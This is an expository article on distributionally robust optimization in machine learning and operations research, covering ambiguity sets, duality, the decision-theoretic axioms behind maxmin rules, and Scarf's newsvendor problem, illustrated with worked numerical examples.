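# Distributionally robust optimization and ambiguity sets in machine learning

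## What distributionally robust optimization is

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions or training statistical models when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. The user specifies a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision or model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. The usual approach is to estimate one distribution from data and treat it as correct. DRO developed mainly in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to order. Machine-learning researchers adopted it for models that have to work on data they were not trained on.

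### Expected loss, and why optimizing on a sample disappoints

Write θ for the decision. In a stock-ordering problem θ is the quantity ordered; in machine learning it is the list of numbers, the parameters, that training adjusts. Write Z for whatever is still unknown at the time of the decision, such as next week's demand, or the next example a model will meet together with its correct label. The loss ℓ(θ, Z) measures how badly decision θ turns out when Z happens. If Z follows a distribution P, a natural goal is the lowest average loss under P, which is the expected loss:

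$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(\theta, Z)\right]$$

Nobody knows P, though. What people have is a sample of n observations, and the usual step is to minimize the average loss over those instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which operations researchers call sample average approximation. It treats the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observations probability 1/n, as if it were the true distribution.

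The same data are used both to score the candidate decisions and to choose among them. A candidate can score well because it is good or because it happens to suit this particular sample, and choosing the best score favors both. The chosen candidate's score is therefore too good on average. In machine learning this is overfitting. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions and showed that it appears even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

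Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options whose true value is zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. It is largest when the true values are equal, and it shrinks as they move apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

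In general, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which averages zero. The signs flip for losses, so the lowest average loss on a sample tends to be too low.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that mixes each estimate with a prior expectation. DRO instead raises each candidate's score to the expected loss it would have if the probabilities were somewhat worse for it than the data suggest.

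### The min-sup problem

In symbols, DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta, Z)\right]$$

where 𝒰 is the ambiguity set and "sup" (supremum) means the maximum, or the value approached when no single distribution attains one. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Fix a decision θ. Search the ambiguity set for the distribution Q that makes its expected loss largest, and record that loss as the score of θ. Then choose the θ with the lowest score. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the inner maximization "nature's subproblem", as though nature saw the decision first and then picked the probabilities to hurt it.

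Many ambiguity sets have the form of a ball:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, Q : D(Q, \hat{P}) \le r \,\}$$

Here P̂ is the reference distribution at the centre of the set, usually the empirical one. D measures the difference between two distributions, and the radius r sets how much difference the user allows. For the usual choices of D, a radius of zero leaves only P̂ in the set, and DRO becomes ERM.

An invented example shows the whole procedure. A traveller can reach the airport by route A, route B or train (option C). The roads may be clear, busy or blocked by a closed bridge, with probabilities estimated from past trips at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the loss in arbitrary units of delay.

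| Option | Clear (0.6) | Busy (0.3) | Bridge closed (0.1) | Expected loss | Worst single outcome | Worst expected loss if 0.1 of probability can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 | **2.2** | 10 | 3.1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 | **2.9** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 4.0 |

ERM picks A because its expected loss, 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2, is the lowest. Minimizing the worst-case loss ignores the probabilities and picks C, whose loss never exceeds 4.

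For DRO, let the ambiguity set contain every distribution obtained from the estimate by moving at most 0.1 of the probability between outcomes. The worst such move for A shifts 0.1 from clear roads (loss 1) to the closed bridge (loss 10). The probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A's expected loss rises by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, to 3.1. The same move raises B's expected loss by only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, to 2.9. No move raises C's expected loss. DRO therefore picks B, which neither of the other two rules chooses.

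The best option depends on the radius. If an amount r of probability can move, up to the 0.6 assigned to clear roads, A scores 2.2 + 9r, B scores 2.6 + 3r and C stays at 4. A is best while r is below 1/15 (about 0.067), B is best from there to 7/15 (about 0.47), and C is best beyond that. Once all the probability can move, the worst-case distribution puts it all on the worst outcome. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) describe the general pattern in their review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A set that holds only the true distribution gives ordinary stochastic optimization, a set that holds every distribution on the possible outcomes gives worst-outcome robust optimization, and DRO covers the cases in between.

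Protecting against the worst case can also increase the loss. If the estimated probabilities are correct, a traveller who takes B loses 0.4 more per trip than one who takes A. If 0.1 of the probability moves the other way, so that the bridge never closes, the loss is 2.3 for B and 1.3 for A. The bridge closure is a rare event, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that worst-case methods tend to overcompensate for such events.

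### Sampling error and distribution shift

What could justify the figure of 0.1? There are two quite different answers.

Suppose the estimates come from 100 past trips, and the bridge was closed on ten of them. The standard error of the estimated closure probability, 0.1, is about 0.03. B beats A only if more than 0.067 of the probability can move, which is a little over two standard errors, so a cautious traveller has a modest case for B. After 10,000 trips with the same proportions, the standard error is 0.003 and the traveller no longer has that case. This kind of caution protects against sampling error. It assumes that the future resembles the past but that the sample represents the past imperfectly.

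Now suppose instead that repairs on the bridge are due to start next month. The 10,000 trips accurately record conditions that are about to end. Someone who thinks closures could become twice as common still has a reason to take B, and more data from before the repairs would not weaken that reason. Taking B protects against distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one in which the model or decision is used.

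Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, assign both problems to DRO and separate them from a third, contamination, where the records themselves contain errors. The remedy for contamination is nearly the opposite of DRO's. If some of the recorded closures were typing mistakes, the traveller should give them less weight, whereas DRO would give them more. In Blanchet and colleagues' formulation, DRO minimizes a maximum over distributions because the change comes after the decision, while robust statistics minimizes a minimum because the data are already corrupted and the statistician is looking for a plausible clean version.

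An ambiguity set that suits one of DRO's two purposes can fail at the other, most obviously because of its size. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing statistical guarantees require the set's radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. A shrinking radius is sensible for preventing overfitting, but it gives very little protection against a shift that stays the same size however much data one collects.

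Their own analysis covers the second case. For a model trained by ERM, they bound the excess loss after a shift, meaning the loss above the best achievable in the new conditions. The bound grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions, and they give an example showing that this dependence cannot be improved in general. The bound for DRO instead uses the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of the ambiguity set, which is zero if the set contains the new distribution. A larger radius can reduce this distance, but it also increases a penalty term in the bound. Both results are upper bounds on the excess loss, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove that DRO does better on any given problem.

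The shape of an ambiguity set also matters. Some sets only allow the observations to be reweighted. Under the divergences behind these sets, as Blanchet and colleagues define them, any distribution that puts probability on something outside the sample is infinitely far away. Such a set can include more frequent bridge closures, but not a flooded tunnel that nobody has yet recorded, however large the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that even when a set can reach the true distribution, it may need a larger radius to do so if its geometry fits the real uncertainty badly, and the larger set also includes distributions that the user had no need to guard against.

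The two purposes also need separate evidence. A test on fresh data from the training distribution can show that DRO reduced overfitting, but it is very weak evidence of whether the same model would still perform well if the distribution shifted.

### What a convex dual does

The standard way to compute the inner maximization is duality, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a few numbers. Checking every distribution is impossible because there are infinitely many ways to move 0.1 of the probability even with three outcomes, and with continuous data a distribution generally can't be written as a finite list of probabilities.

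In the airport example it takes one number. Remove the limit on how much probability nature can move, and charge a price λ per unit moved instead. Nature's problem then splits into a separate, easy choice for each outcome. It can leave that outcome's probability alone and collect its loss, or move the probability to the worst outcome and collect the largest loss minus λ. Adding back the price of the permitted amount, λr, gives

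$$\lambda r + \sum_{i} p_i \max\left(\ell_i,\ \ell_{\max} - \lambda\right)$$

where p_i is the estimated probability of outcome i, ℓ_i its loss and ℓ_max the largest loss. For any price of zero or more, this is at least as large as the worst expected loss, because no distribution in the set moves more than r and so none pays more than the λr that the formula adds back. For route A with r = 0.1, a price of 8 gives 3.6 and a price of 10 gives 3.2. A price of 9 gives 3.1, the exact answer from the table, and no other price gives less.

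The original problem is awkward to solve because it nests a maximization inside a minimization. The dual is a minimization over λ, so it merges with the minimization over θ into a single problem. The dual is also convex (bowl-shaped) in λ, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the true minimum. If the loss is convex in θ as well, the same holds for the merged problem.

Kuhn and colleagues give the general version. Nature's subproblem has infinitely many variables, which describe the distribution, and finitely many constraints. Its dual has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, one for each possible outcome. Under technical conditions, the two problems have the same optimal value. Without those conditions, the dual still gives an upper bound, so a user who relies on it may overestimate the worst-case expected loss but won't underestimate it. Whether a computer can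 handle the infinitely many constraints depends on the loss and the ambiguity set, and much of the field's technical work is finding combinations where it can.

### Outline of the history

Kuhn and colleagues, like Rahimian and Mehrotra, trace the method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much a shop should order when it knows only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome and uses no probabilities, began with Soyster in 1973 but received little attention until the late 1990s. In economics, the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) is a similar rule that ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Early DRO mostly followed Scarf and defined its sets by moments, such as means and variances. Delage and Ye called this approach "distributionally robust optimization" in 2010, and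 the name became standard. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set still contains implausible distributions no matter how much data is collected. That led Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, to use neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, which can shrink as data accumulate. Some neighbourhoods are defined by divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions assign. Others use Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. From about 2018, several groups made Wasserstein neighbourhoods work for continuous data. Machine learning researchers also found that familiar techniques already solved DRO problems, and the review by Blanchet and colleagues lists ridge regression, the lasso, AdaBoost and dropout among them. Others built new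 training methods on the idea, including group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss among several predefined groups.

### The choices left to the user

The min-sup formula leaves most of the substance open. Anyone who applies it has to settle:

1. What to count as loss. One option is the loss itself; another is the excess loss over the best decision for the same distribution, which matters when some conditions are hard for every decision.
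2. The reference distribution, if the set has one. The empirical distribution is the usual choice, but a user who knows something about future conditions may want another.
3. The kind of set, which fixes whether nature can reweight observations, shift them to new values, or do anything that respects a few known averages.
4. The radius. The data can help to set it against sampling error, but for a shift it needs some outside knowledge of how conditions might change.
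5. The method of computation, exact or approximate.
6. The test, including which data to use and which simpler method to compare against.

Before all of these comes the question of whether the worst case is a sensible thing to optimize in the first place.

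## Deciding whether the worst case is the right criterion

DRO ranks decisions by their worst expected loss, which is one of many cautious rules for deciding under uncertainty. The best-developed argument for this rule comes from economics and starts with how people bet.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The player compares bet I with bet II, then bet III with bet IV, each of which pays $100 or nothing. Let b be the proportion of black balls in the urn, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

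| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Black | b | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No single value of b fits both choices. Preferring I to II means acting as if b were below 1/3, while preferring IV to III means acting as if 1 − b were below 2/3, and so as if b were above 1/3. The size of the prize makes no difference.

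Maxmin expected utility ranks the bets by the last column, which puts I above II (1/3 to 0) and IV above III (2/3 to 1/3), matching the common pattern. The lowest chance for II comes from an urn without black balls, and the lowest chance for III from one without yellow balls. The worst-case distribution in DRO likewise depends on the decision. A rule based only on the worst single outcome could not explain the choices, because every bet can pay nothing.

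The pattern violates the sure-thing principle in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. According to that principle, an outcome on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Within each pair, both bets pay the same on yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical. Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their choices after he showed them the conflict. Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people need more practice in following the axioms.

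Ellsberg's reports were informal, but Kuhn and colleagues list many later studies that found ambiguity aversion in financial markets, insurance and even rhesus macaques. These studies are good evidence that the behaviour is common, but they give someone training a model little reason to imitate it.

### The axioms behind the rule

A stronger case would derive the rule from principles that a careful person might accept on reflection. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 article, gave such a derivation. They consider a person who ranks acts, where an act yields some lottery over prizes in each possible state of the world. They prove that the ranking satisfies five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that

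$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \ \ge\ \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

where f ≽ g means that the person likes f at least as much as g. With losses in place of utilities the minimum becomes a maximum, and the result is DRO's objective. A sixth axiom, that the person is not indifferent between all acts, makes C unique.

Three of the five axioms are standard. The ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

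*Certainty independence* weakens the classical independence axiom, under which someone who prefers f to g must still prefer f after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h gives the same lottery in every state. In the urn example, mixing bets I and II half and half with a bet on yellow gives a half chance of bet III and a half chance of bet IV, respectively. The classical axiom would force anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV. But the yellow bet cancels the doubt about b when added to the black bet, and introduces that doubt when added to the red bet. A constant act can't hedge in this way, so the weaker axiom allows Ellsberg's pattern.

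*Uncertainty aversion* requires that someone who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either act. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest winning chance of zero, while a half-and-half mixture of the two wins with chance 1/3 whatever the split between black and yellow in the urn.

The proof translates these axioms into properties of a score for each act. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to the utility in every state adds the same constant to the score, and that multiplying the utilities by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Uncertainty aversion implies that the score of a sum of utilities is at least the sum of their scores. Any monotonic score with these properties is the minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions, and that set is C.

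### Risk aversion leads to the same formula

Finance has a parallel theorem about coherent risk measures, which assign a number to an uncertain loss. These measures have almost the same properties as Gilboa and Schmeidler's score, with signs reversed because they apply to losses. A coherent risk measure never falls when the loss rises in every state, it shifts and scales with the loss, and the risk of two losses together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Kuhn and colleagues credit Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) and Delbaen (2002) with showing that every such measure that also meets a continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

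The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst given fraction of cases. In the airport example, route A has a loss of 1 on clear roads, 2 on busy roads and 10 when the bridge is closed, with estimated probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The worst 20% of trips are half bridge closures and half busy roads, so the CVaR at 20% is 6. This equals the highest expected loss under any distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as estimated. The worst such distribution puts probability 0.5 on a closure and 0.5 on busy roads.

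So the same objective suits two different travellers. One trusts the probabilities completely and dislikes very bad trips. The other cares only about the average but suspects that closures may be five times as common as the records suggest. We can't distinguish them by their choices on a single day. As data accumulate, a traveller who worries only about sampling error shrinks the ambiguity set, while the risk-averse traveller and one who fears a coming shift keep the same objective.

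### Penalties and beliefs in place of a hard limit

Maxmin treats all distributions in the ambiguity set alike and excludes those outside it. Economists have proposed smoother rules, which also correspond to training objectives.

| Preference model | Treatment of doubtful probabilities | Objective to minimize over θ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Trust the estimate | $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]$ |
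| Maxmin | Allow any distribution in a set | $\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ |
| Multiplier | Charge nature for moving away from the estimate | $\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$ |
| Smooth ambiguity | Weigh distributions by belief and dislike variation among them | $\int \varphi(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell])\, d\Pi(Q)$ |

The variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replace the ambiguity set with a penalty on each distribution. Maxmin is the case in which the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. Multiplier preferences, which come from Hansen and Sargent's work on robust economic policy, are the case in which the penalty on a distribution Q is a coefficient λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to the reference probability. Melo (2022), in *On the Distributional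 Robustness of Finite Rational Inattention Models*, credits Strzalecki with an axiomatic study of the link between these preferences and robustness, and identifies the KL version with the entropic risk measure from finance.

The objective in the table comes from solving nature's problem exactly:

$$\sup_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) \right\} = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\exp(\ell/\lambda)\right]$$

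Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each estimated probability by exp(ℓ/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. For any Q, the expression in braces equals the right-hand side minus λ KL(Q‖Q*). That divergence is zero when Q is Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* maximizes the expression. Putting a hard limit on Q's divergence from the estimated distribution gives a closely related formula that also requires optimizing over λ.

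With a penalty of 5, airport routes A and B score 3.26 and 2.69, so the traveller takes B, which has the lower score. The worst-case probability of a bridge closure is 0.38 for A and 0.16 for B, because a closure adds less to the loss on B. With a penalty of 20, the scores are 2.39 and 2.62, and the traveller takes A.

The coefficient on the KL penalty is in the same units as the loss, so changing those units without rescaling the coefficient can change the chosen route. If someone records delays in units a quarter as long, every loss becomes four times larger, and a coefficient left at 20 now selects route B. The same sensitivity to scale violates certainty independence. Suppose the traveller has a one in four chance of having to make the trip and otherwise suffers a fixed loss. With a coefficient of 5, the best route changes from B to A, although the axiom requires it to stay the same.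 Training with a KL penalty therefore gives up one of the two axioms that support the hard ambiguity set.

The smooth ambiguity criterion, due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, uses a belief Π about which distribution is true. It computes the expected loss under each candidate distribution, applies an increasing convex function φ, and averages the results over Π. Suppose the traveller gives equal weight to the estimated probabilities and to a forecast that moves 0.1 of probability from clear roads to closures. Route A's expected loss is 2.2 under the estimate and 3.1 under the forecast, while route B's is 2.6 and 2.9. Route A has the lower average loss (2.65 against 2.75), but route B has the lower worst-case loss (2.9 against 3.1). With φ(t) = exp(t/β) and the result converted back to units of loss, A is still slightly better at β = 1 (2.75 against 2.76), but B is better at β = 0.5 (2.77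 against 2.83).

Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turned this into a training method. They represent belief about the data distribution with a Dirichlet process posterior, a probability distribution over distributions that does not restrict them to a family such as the normal. Its centre is a weighted average of the empirical distribution and a prior guess, with weights n and α. If φ is linear, the method minimizes the average of the expected losses under these two distributions, with the same weights. In linear regression with a standard normal prior guess, this is ridge regression with penalty weight α/n, and a different prior guess gives the lasso.

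With an exponential φ, and under technical conditions, Bariletto and Ho's criterion is equivalent to a worst case over beliefs about distributions, with a KL penalty for departing from the posterior. A large β recovers the plain average, and a β near zero recovers a maxmin rule. A Dirichlet process puts some probability near every distribution on the outcomes that its centre allows, so the worst case under the maxmin rule comes close to the worst single outcome. They also prove that the criterion converges to φ of the true expected loss as the sample grows. Like an ambiguity set whose radius shrinks with the sample, it therefore offers no lasting protection against distribution shift.

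### The theorem does not supply the set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's set C describes a person's preferences, and an observer would infer it from the person's choices. A DRO user instead builds a set from data and then uses it to choose. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) points out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's model does not include the decision maker's information. Nothing in the model requires C to be the set of distributions that the evidence allows.

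In the urn example, a player whose C lets b vary only from 0.30 to 0.36 makes the same two choices as a player whose C covers the whole range from 0 to 2/3. The axioms also allow C to have only one member. Ordinary expected utility satisfies all of them, so a person can accept the axioms without being committed to robustness.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a reading in which C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem and the axioms lead to Abraham Wald's minimax rule. This is the reading DRO needs, but it takes C as given.

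Gajdos and colleagues fix part of this problem by including the information in the model. Their decision maker ranks pairs of an act and the set of distributions that the information allows. Their axioms give a maxmin rule over distributions selected from the allowed set, and further axioms imply that the selected set is the allowed set shrunk towards its centre. An act's score is then ε times its worst expected utility over the full set plus 1 − ε times its expected utility at the centre. With ε = 0.5, b ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 in the urn, and bets II and III score 1/6 and 1/2. Any ε above zero gives Ellsberg's pattern, and ε = 0 gives expected utility. In this model, a radius smaller than the evidence would allow need not be a mistake, but ε measures the decision maker's attitude, so it can't be estimated from the data.

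A poorly chosen ambiguity set can make DRO ignore the data. *A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing* (Kurihara, Yamakawa and Izunaga, 2026) studies forecasters who must assign a probability to each of several categories and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the category that occurs. It shows that, for any compact convex set containing a distribution with no zero probabilities, DRO picks the member with the highest entropy, the one closest to uniform in that sense. DRO therefore picks the uniform distribution whenever the set contains it. With the airport's estimates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this happens once the user lets 0.27 of the probability move. The robust forecast is then one third for each outcome, regardless of the past trips.

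What the axioms support, then, is the form of the objective and not any particular set or radius.

### Changing plans and tossing coins

Maxmin can also lead to inconsistent choices when information arrives in stages. Suppose a player has chosen bet IV over III and then learns that the ball is not yellow. Once the player updates every possible urn on this news, the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The lowest chance of winning is now 1/3 for bet III and zero for bet IV, so the player wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. The player therefore knows before the news arrives that III will look at least as good as IV either way, but still picks IV.

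One reply is to choose a plan once and stick to it. That is reasonable for a model that stays fixed after training, since there is only one decision, but harder to accept for a stock policy that managers revise every week.

The usual reply for sequential problems is to restrict the set. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, use a rectangular ambiguity set, in which nature may choose a new distribution at each step regardless of its earlier choices. A user can then calculate the worst case one step at a time and find a consistent policy by working backwards from the last decision. In the urn example, however, a rectangular set combines any possible chance of yellow with any possible split between red and black, so it includes an urn with only red balls, which contradicts the one thing the player knew. With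 that set, bet III beats bet IV from the start, so maxmin becomes consistent but no longer explains the choice it was supposed to explain.

A worst-case rule can also favour a random decision over every fixed one, which never happens with a single known distribution. If only black and yellow bets are on offer, each has a lowest winning chance of zero, but a player who tosses a coin to choose between them wins with chance 1/3. The advantage is real here because the balls were in the urn before the toss. If nature could fill the urn after seeing the result, the lowest chance would be zero again. Bäuerle and Glauner let nature respond to the action actually taken, and they prove that a non-random policy is then optimal, unlike in classical zero-sum games. An attacker who can inspect a deployed model is in the same position as nature in their setup.

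Flipping a coin between two decisions also adds nothing when the loss is convex in the decision and a compromise is possible. For example, ordering the amount halfway between two stock orders has an expected loss no higher than flipping a fair coin between them, whatever the distribution. Randomizing helps mainly with choices that can't be blended, such as which of two sites to build on.

### Worst-case loss or worst-case excess loss

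So far, the worst case has meant the distribution with the highest loss. In prediction, part of that loss may be noise that no model could remove, so the worst distribution may just be the noisiest one.

In an example with two groups, the best attainable loss is 0.5 for group A and 0.1 for group B, and the user must choose between two models.

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst loss | Excess on A | Excess on B | Worst excess loss |
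|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.05** |

Worst-case loss selects model 1, whose loss is 0.05 lower than model 2's on group A but 0.25 higher on group B. Worst-case excess loss, also called minimax regret, selects model 2. Allowing any mixture of the two groups changes neither choice. A model's loss is linear in the group proportions and its excess loss is convex in them, so each reaches its maximum when the mixture contains only one group.

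Model 2 seems the sensible choice if the groups differ only in how noisy their labels are. But if the loss measures actual harm to people, members of group A are the worst off under both models, and a user may reasonably refuse to make them even worse off.

Excess loss, however, requires the best attainable loss for each distribution, which nobody observes. DoReMi, a method for choosing language-model training data, substitutes the loss of a small reference model. The ranking can also depend on models that nobody would use. Suppose someone finds a third model with a loss of 0.2 on A and 0.9 on B. Its worst excess loss is 0.8, so nobody would choose it, but it lowers the best attainable loss on A to 0.2. The worst excess losses of models 1 and 2 become 0.30 and 0.35, so the criterion now selects model 1 instead of model 2.

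Ellsberg's urn does not support minimax regret either. Excess loss in a choice between two bets depends only on the difference between them, and III differs from IV exactly as I differs from II, so both pairs are ties under this criterion. Gilboa and Schmeidler also state that their result applies to minimax loss, not minimax regret.

The case for using excess loss as the criterion is strongest when conditions will shift and the user wants a model close to the best one for the new conditions. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, October 2026) cites Agarwal and Zhang (2022) for the general finding that differences in irreducible loss can give DRO the larger regret, and measures how large the gap can get in linear regression with squared error. In the paper's setup, an adversary picks the distribution that the learner sees and another, at most a Wasserstein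 distance ε away, on which the learner's excess loss is evaluated.

The difficulty of a problem depends on a condition number κ, which is high when the true coefficients are large or when the noise is large relative to the variation in the weakest direction of the inputs. For p inputs, m outputs and κ of at least 2, Nietert and Kuhn derive these worst-case excess losses, up to constant factors:

| Method | Worst-case excess loss |
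|---|---|
| ERM | Unbounded |
| DRO | (√min(p, m) · κ + √(mκ)) ε² |
| Minimax regret | κε² |
| ERM with a spectral-norm penalty | κε² |

With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and κ = 4, DRO's rate is 15 times the best possible one. The gap disappears when there are only a few outputs, as in ordinary regression with a single output. For a fixed problem, it also disappears as ε goes to zero, where even ERM attains the best rate. These guarantees cover the most damaging shift of a known size, and the supporting experiments use synthetic data, so neither shows how often DRO loses this much on shifts that occur in practice.

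The spectral-norm penalty adds ε² times the squared largest singular value of the coefficient matrix to the average training loss. It attains the best rate without a search over distributions.

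## Ambiguity sets defined by moments, and chance constraints

The oldest way to specify an ambiguity set is to fix a few moments, usually the mean and variance, and include every distribution that has them. This requires no reference distribution or radius. Scarf's 1958 stock-ordering problem is the standard example and can be solved by hand.

### Scarf's newsvendor

A newsvendor buys x newspapers at cost c each before knowing demand D, and sells them at price p. Unsold newspapers are worthless, so the profit is p min(x, D) − cx. A newsvendor who knew the distribution of D would order just enough to cover demand with probability 1 − c/p, the critical ratio. In Scarf's version of the problem, the newsvendor knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of D.

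Sales equal demand minus unmet demand, and every distribution in the set has the same mean demand. The worst distribution is therefore the one with the highest expected unmet demand, for which *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(D-x)^+\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(x-\mu)^2} - (x-\mu)\right)$$

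Unmet demand, (D − x)⁺, is half the sum of |D − x| and D − x. The second term averages μ − x. The average of the first can't exceed the root of the average of its square, which is the square root in the formula. The two are equal only if |D − x| is constant, so the worst-case demand takes just two values, one above the order and one equally far below it. Substituting the bound into the expected profit and setting the derivative to zero gives

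$$x^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

For a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a price of 10, the orders are:

| Cost | Critical ratio | Robust order | Best order if demand is normal | Worst-case demand for the robust order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 104.1 | 105.1 | 83.7 (probability 0.6) or 124.5 (0.4) |
| 1 | 0.90 | 126.7 | 125.6 | 93.3 (0.9) or 160.0 (0.1) |
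| 0.1 | 0.99 | 198.5 | 146.5 | 98.0 (0.99) or 299.0 (0.01) |

In the first row, if demand is normal, the robust order lowers the expected profit by only 0.09, from 522.7. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, report that Scarf found the two orders very close for critical ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. Above that range, the robust order grows much faster, as the last row shows.

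The formula fails at the other end because demand can't be negative. If the critical ratio is below σ²/(μ² + σ²), the newsvendor orders nothing. In the example this happens only at costs above 9.62, but with a standard deviation of 100 it happens at any cost above 5. At a cost of 6, for example, demand could be 0 or 200 with equal probability. Each paper would then sell half the time, bringing in 5 on average but costing 6. If demand instead followed an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the best order would be 51.

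Wang, Glynn and Ye objected that a two-point demand is unrealistic, and that a decision which guards against it may do badly in more likely conditions. Das and colleagues answer that the order matters more than the distribution behind it. Whatever the price and cost, the same order is optimal for a single continuous distribution, a Student t with two degrees of freedom and its lower part moved to zero. That distribution has infinite variance, which explains the large orders at high critical ratios. When they mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into exponential or lognormal demand in experiments at such ratios, the robust order did better than the order that was optimal for the unmixed distribution. Scarf's rule therefore suits a seller who has reason to expect rare surges, but leads other sellers to overstock. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*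 (2025) instead changes the criterion to give bad outcomes extra weight, and the worst-case demand can then be continuous.

The order also depends on which averages define the ambiguity set. Scarf's rule orders more than the mean whenever the critical ratio is above one half (apart from the order-nothing case). *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) replaces the variance with the mean absolute deviation d and adds a cap b on demand. The cautious newsvendor then orders more than the mean only if b is at most μ + d/(2(1 − η)), where η is the critical ratio. A normal demand with standard deviation 20 has d close to 16, so at a cost of 4 the cap must be 120 or less. With a cap of 150, the newsvendor would order no more than the mean of 100.

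### Allowing for error in the moments

In practice, a newsvendor has to estimate the mean and variance. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) shows that Scarf's rule still holds when the mean is known only to lie in an interval and the variance has only an upper bound. Worst-case profit rises with the mean and falls with the variance, so the newsvendor applies the rule to the lowest mean and the largest variance.

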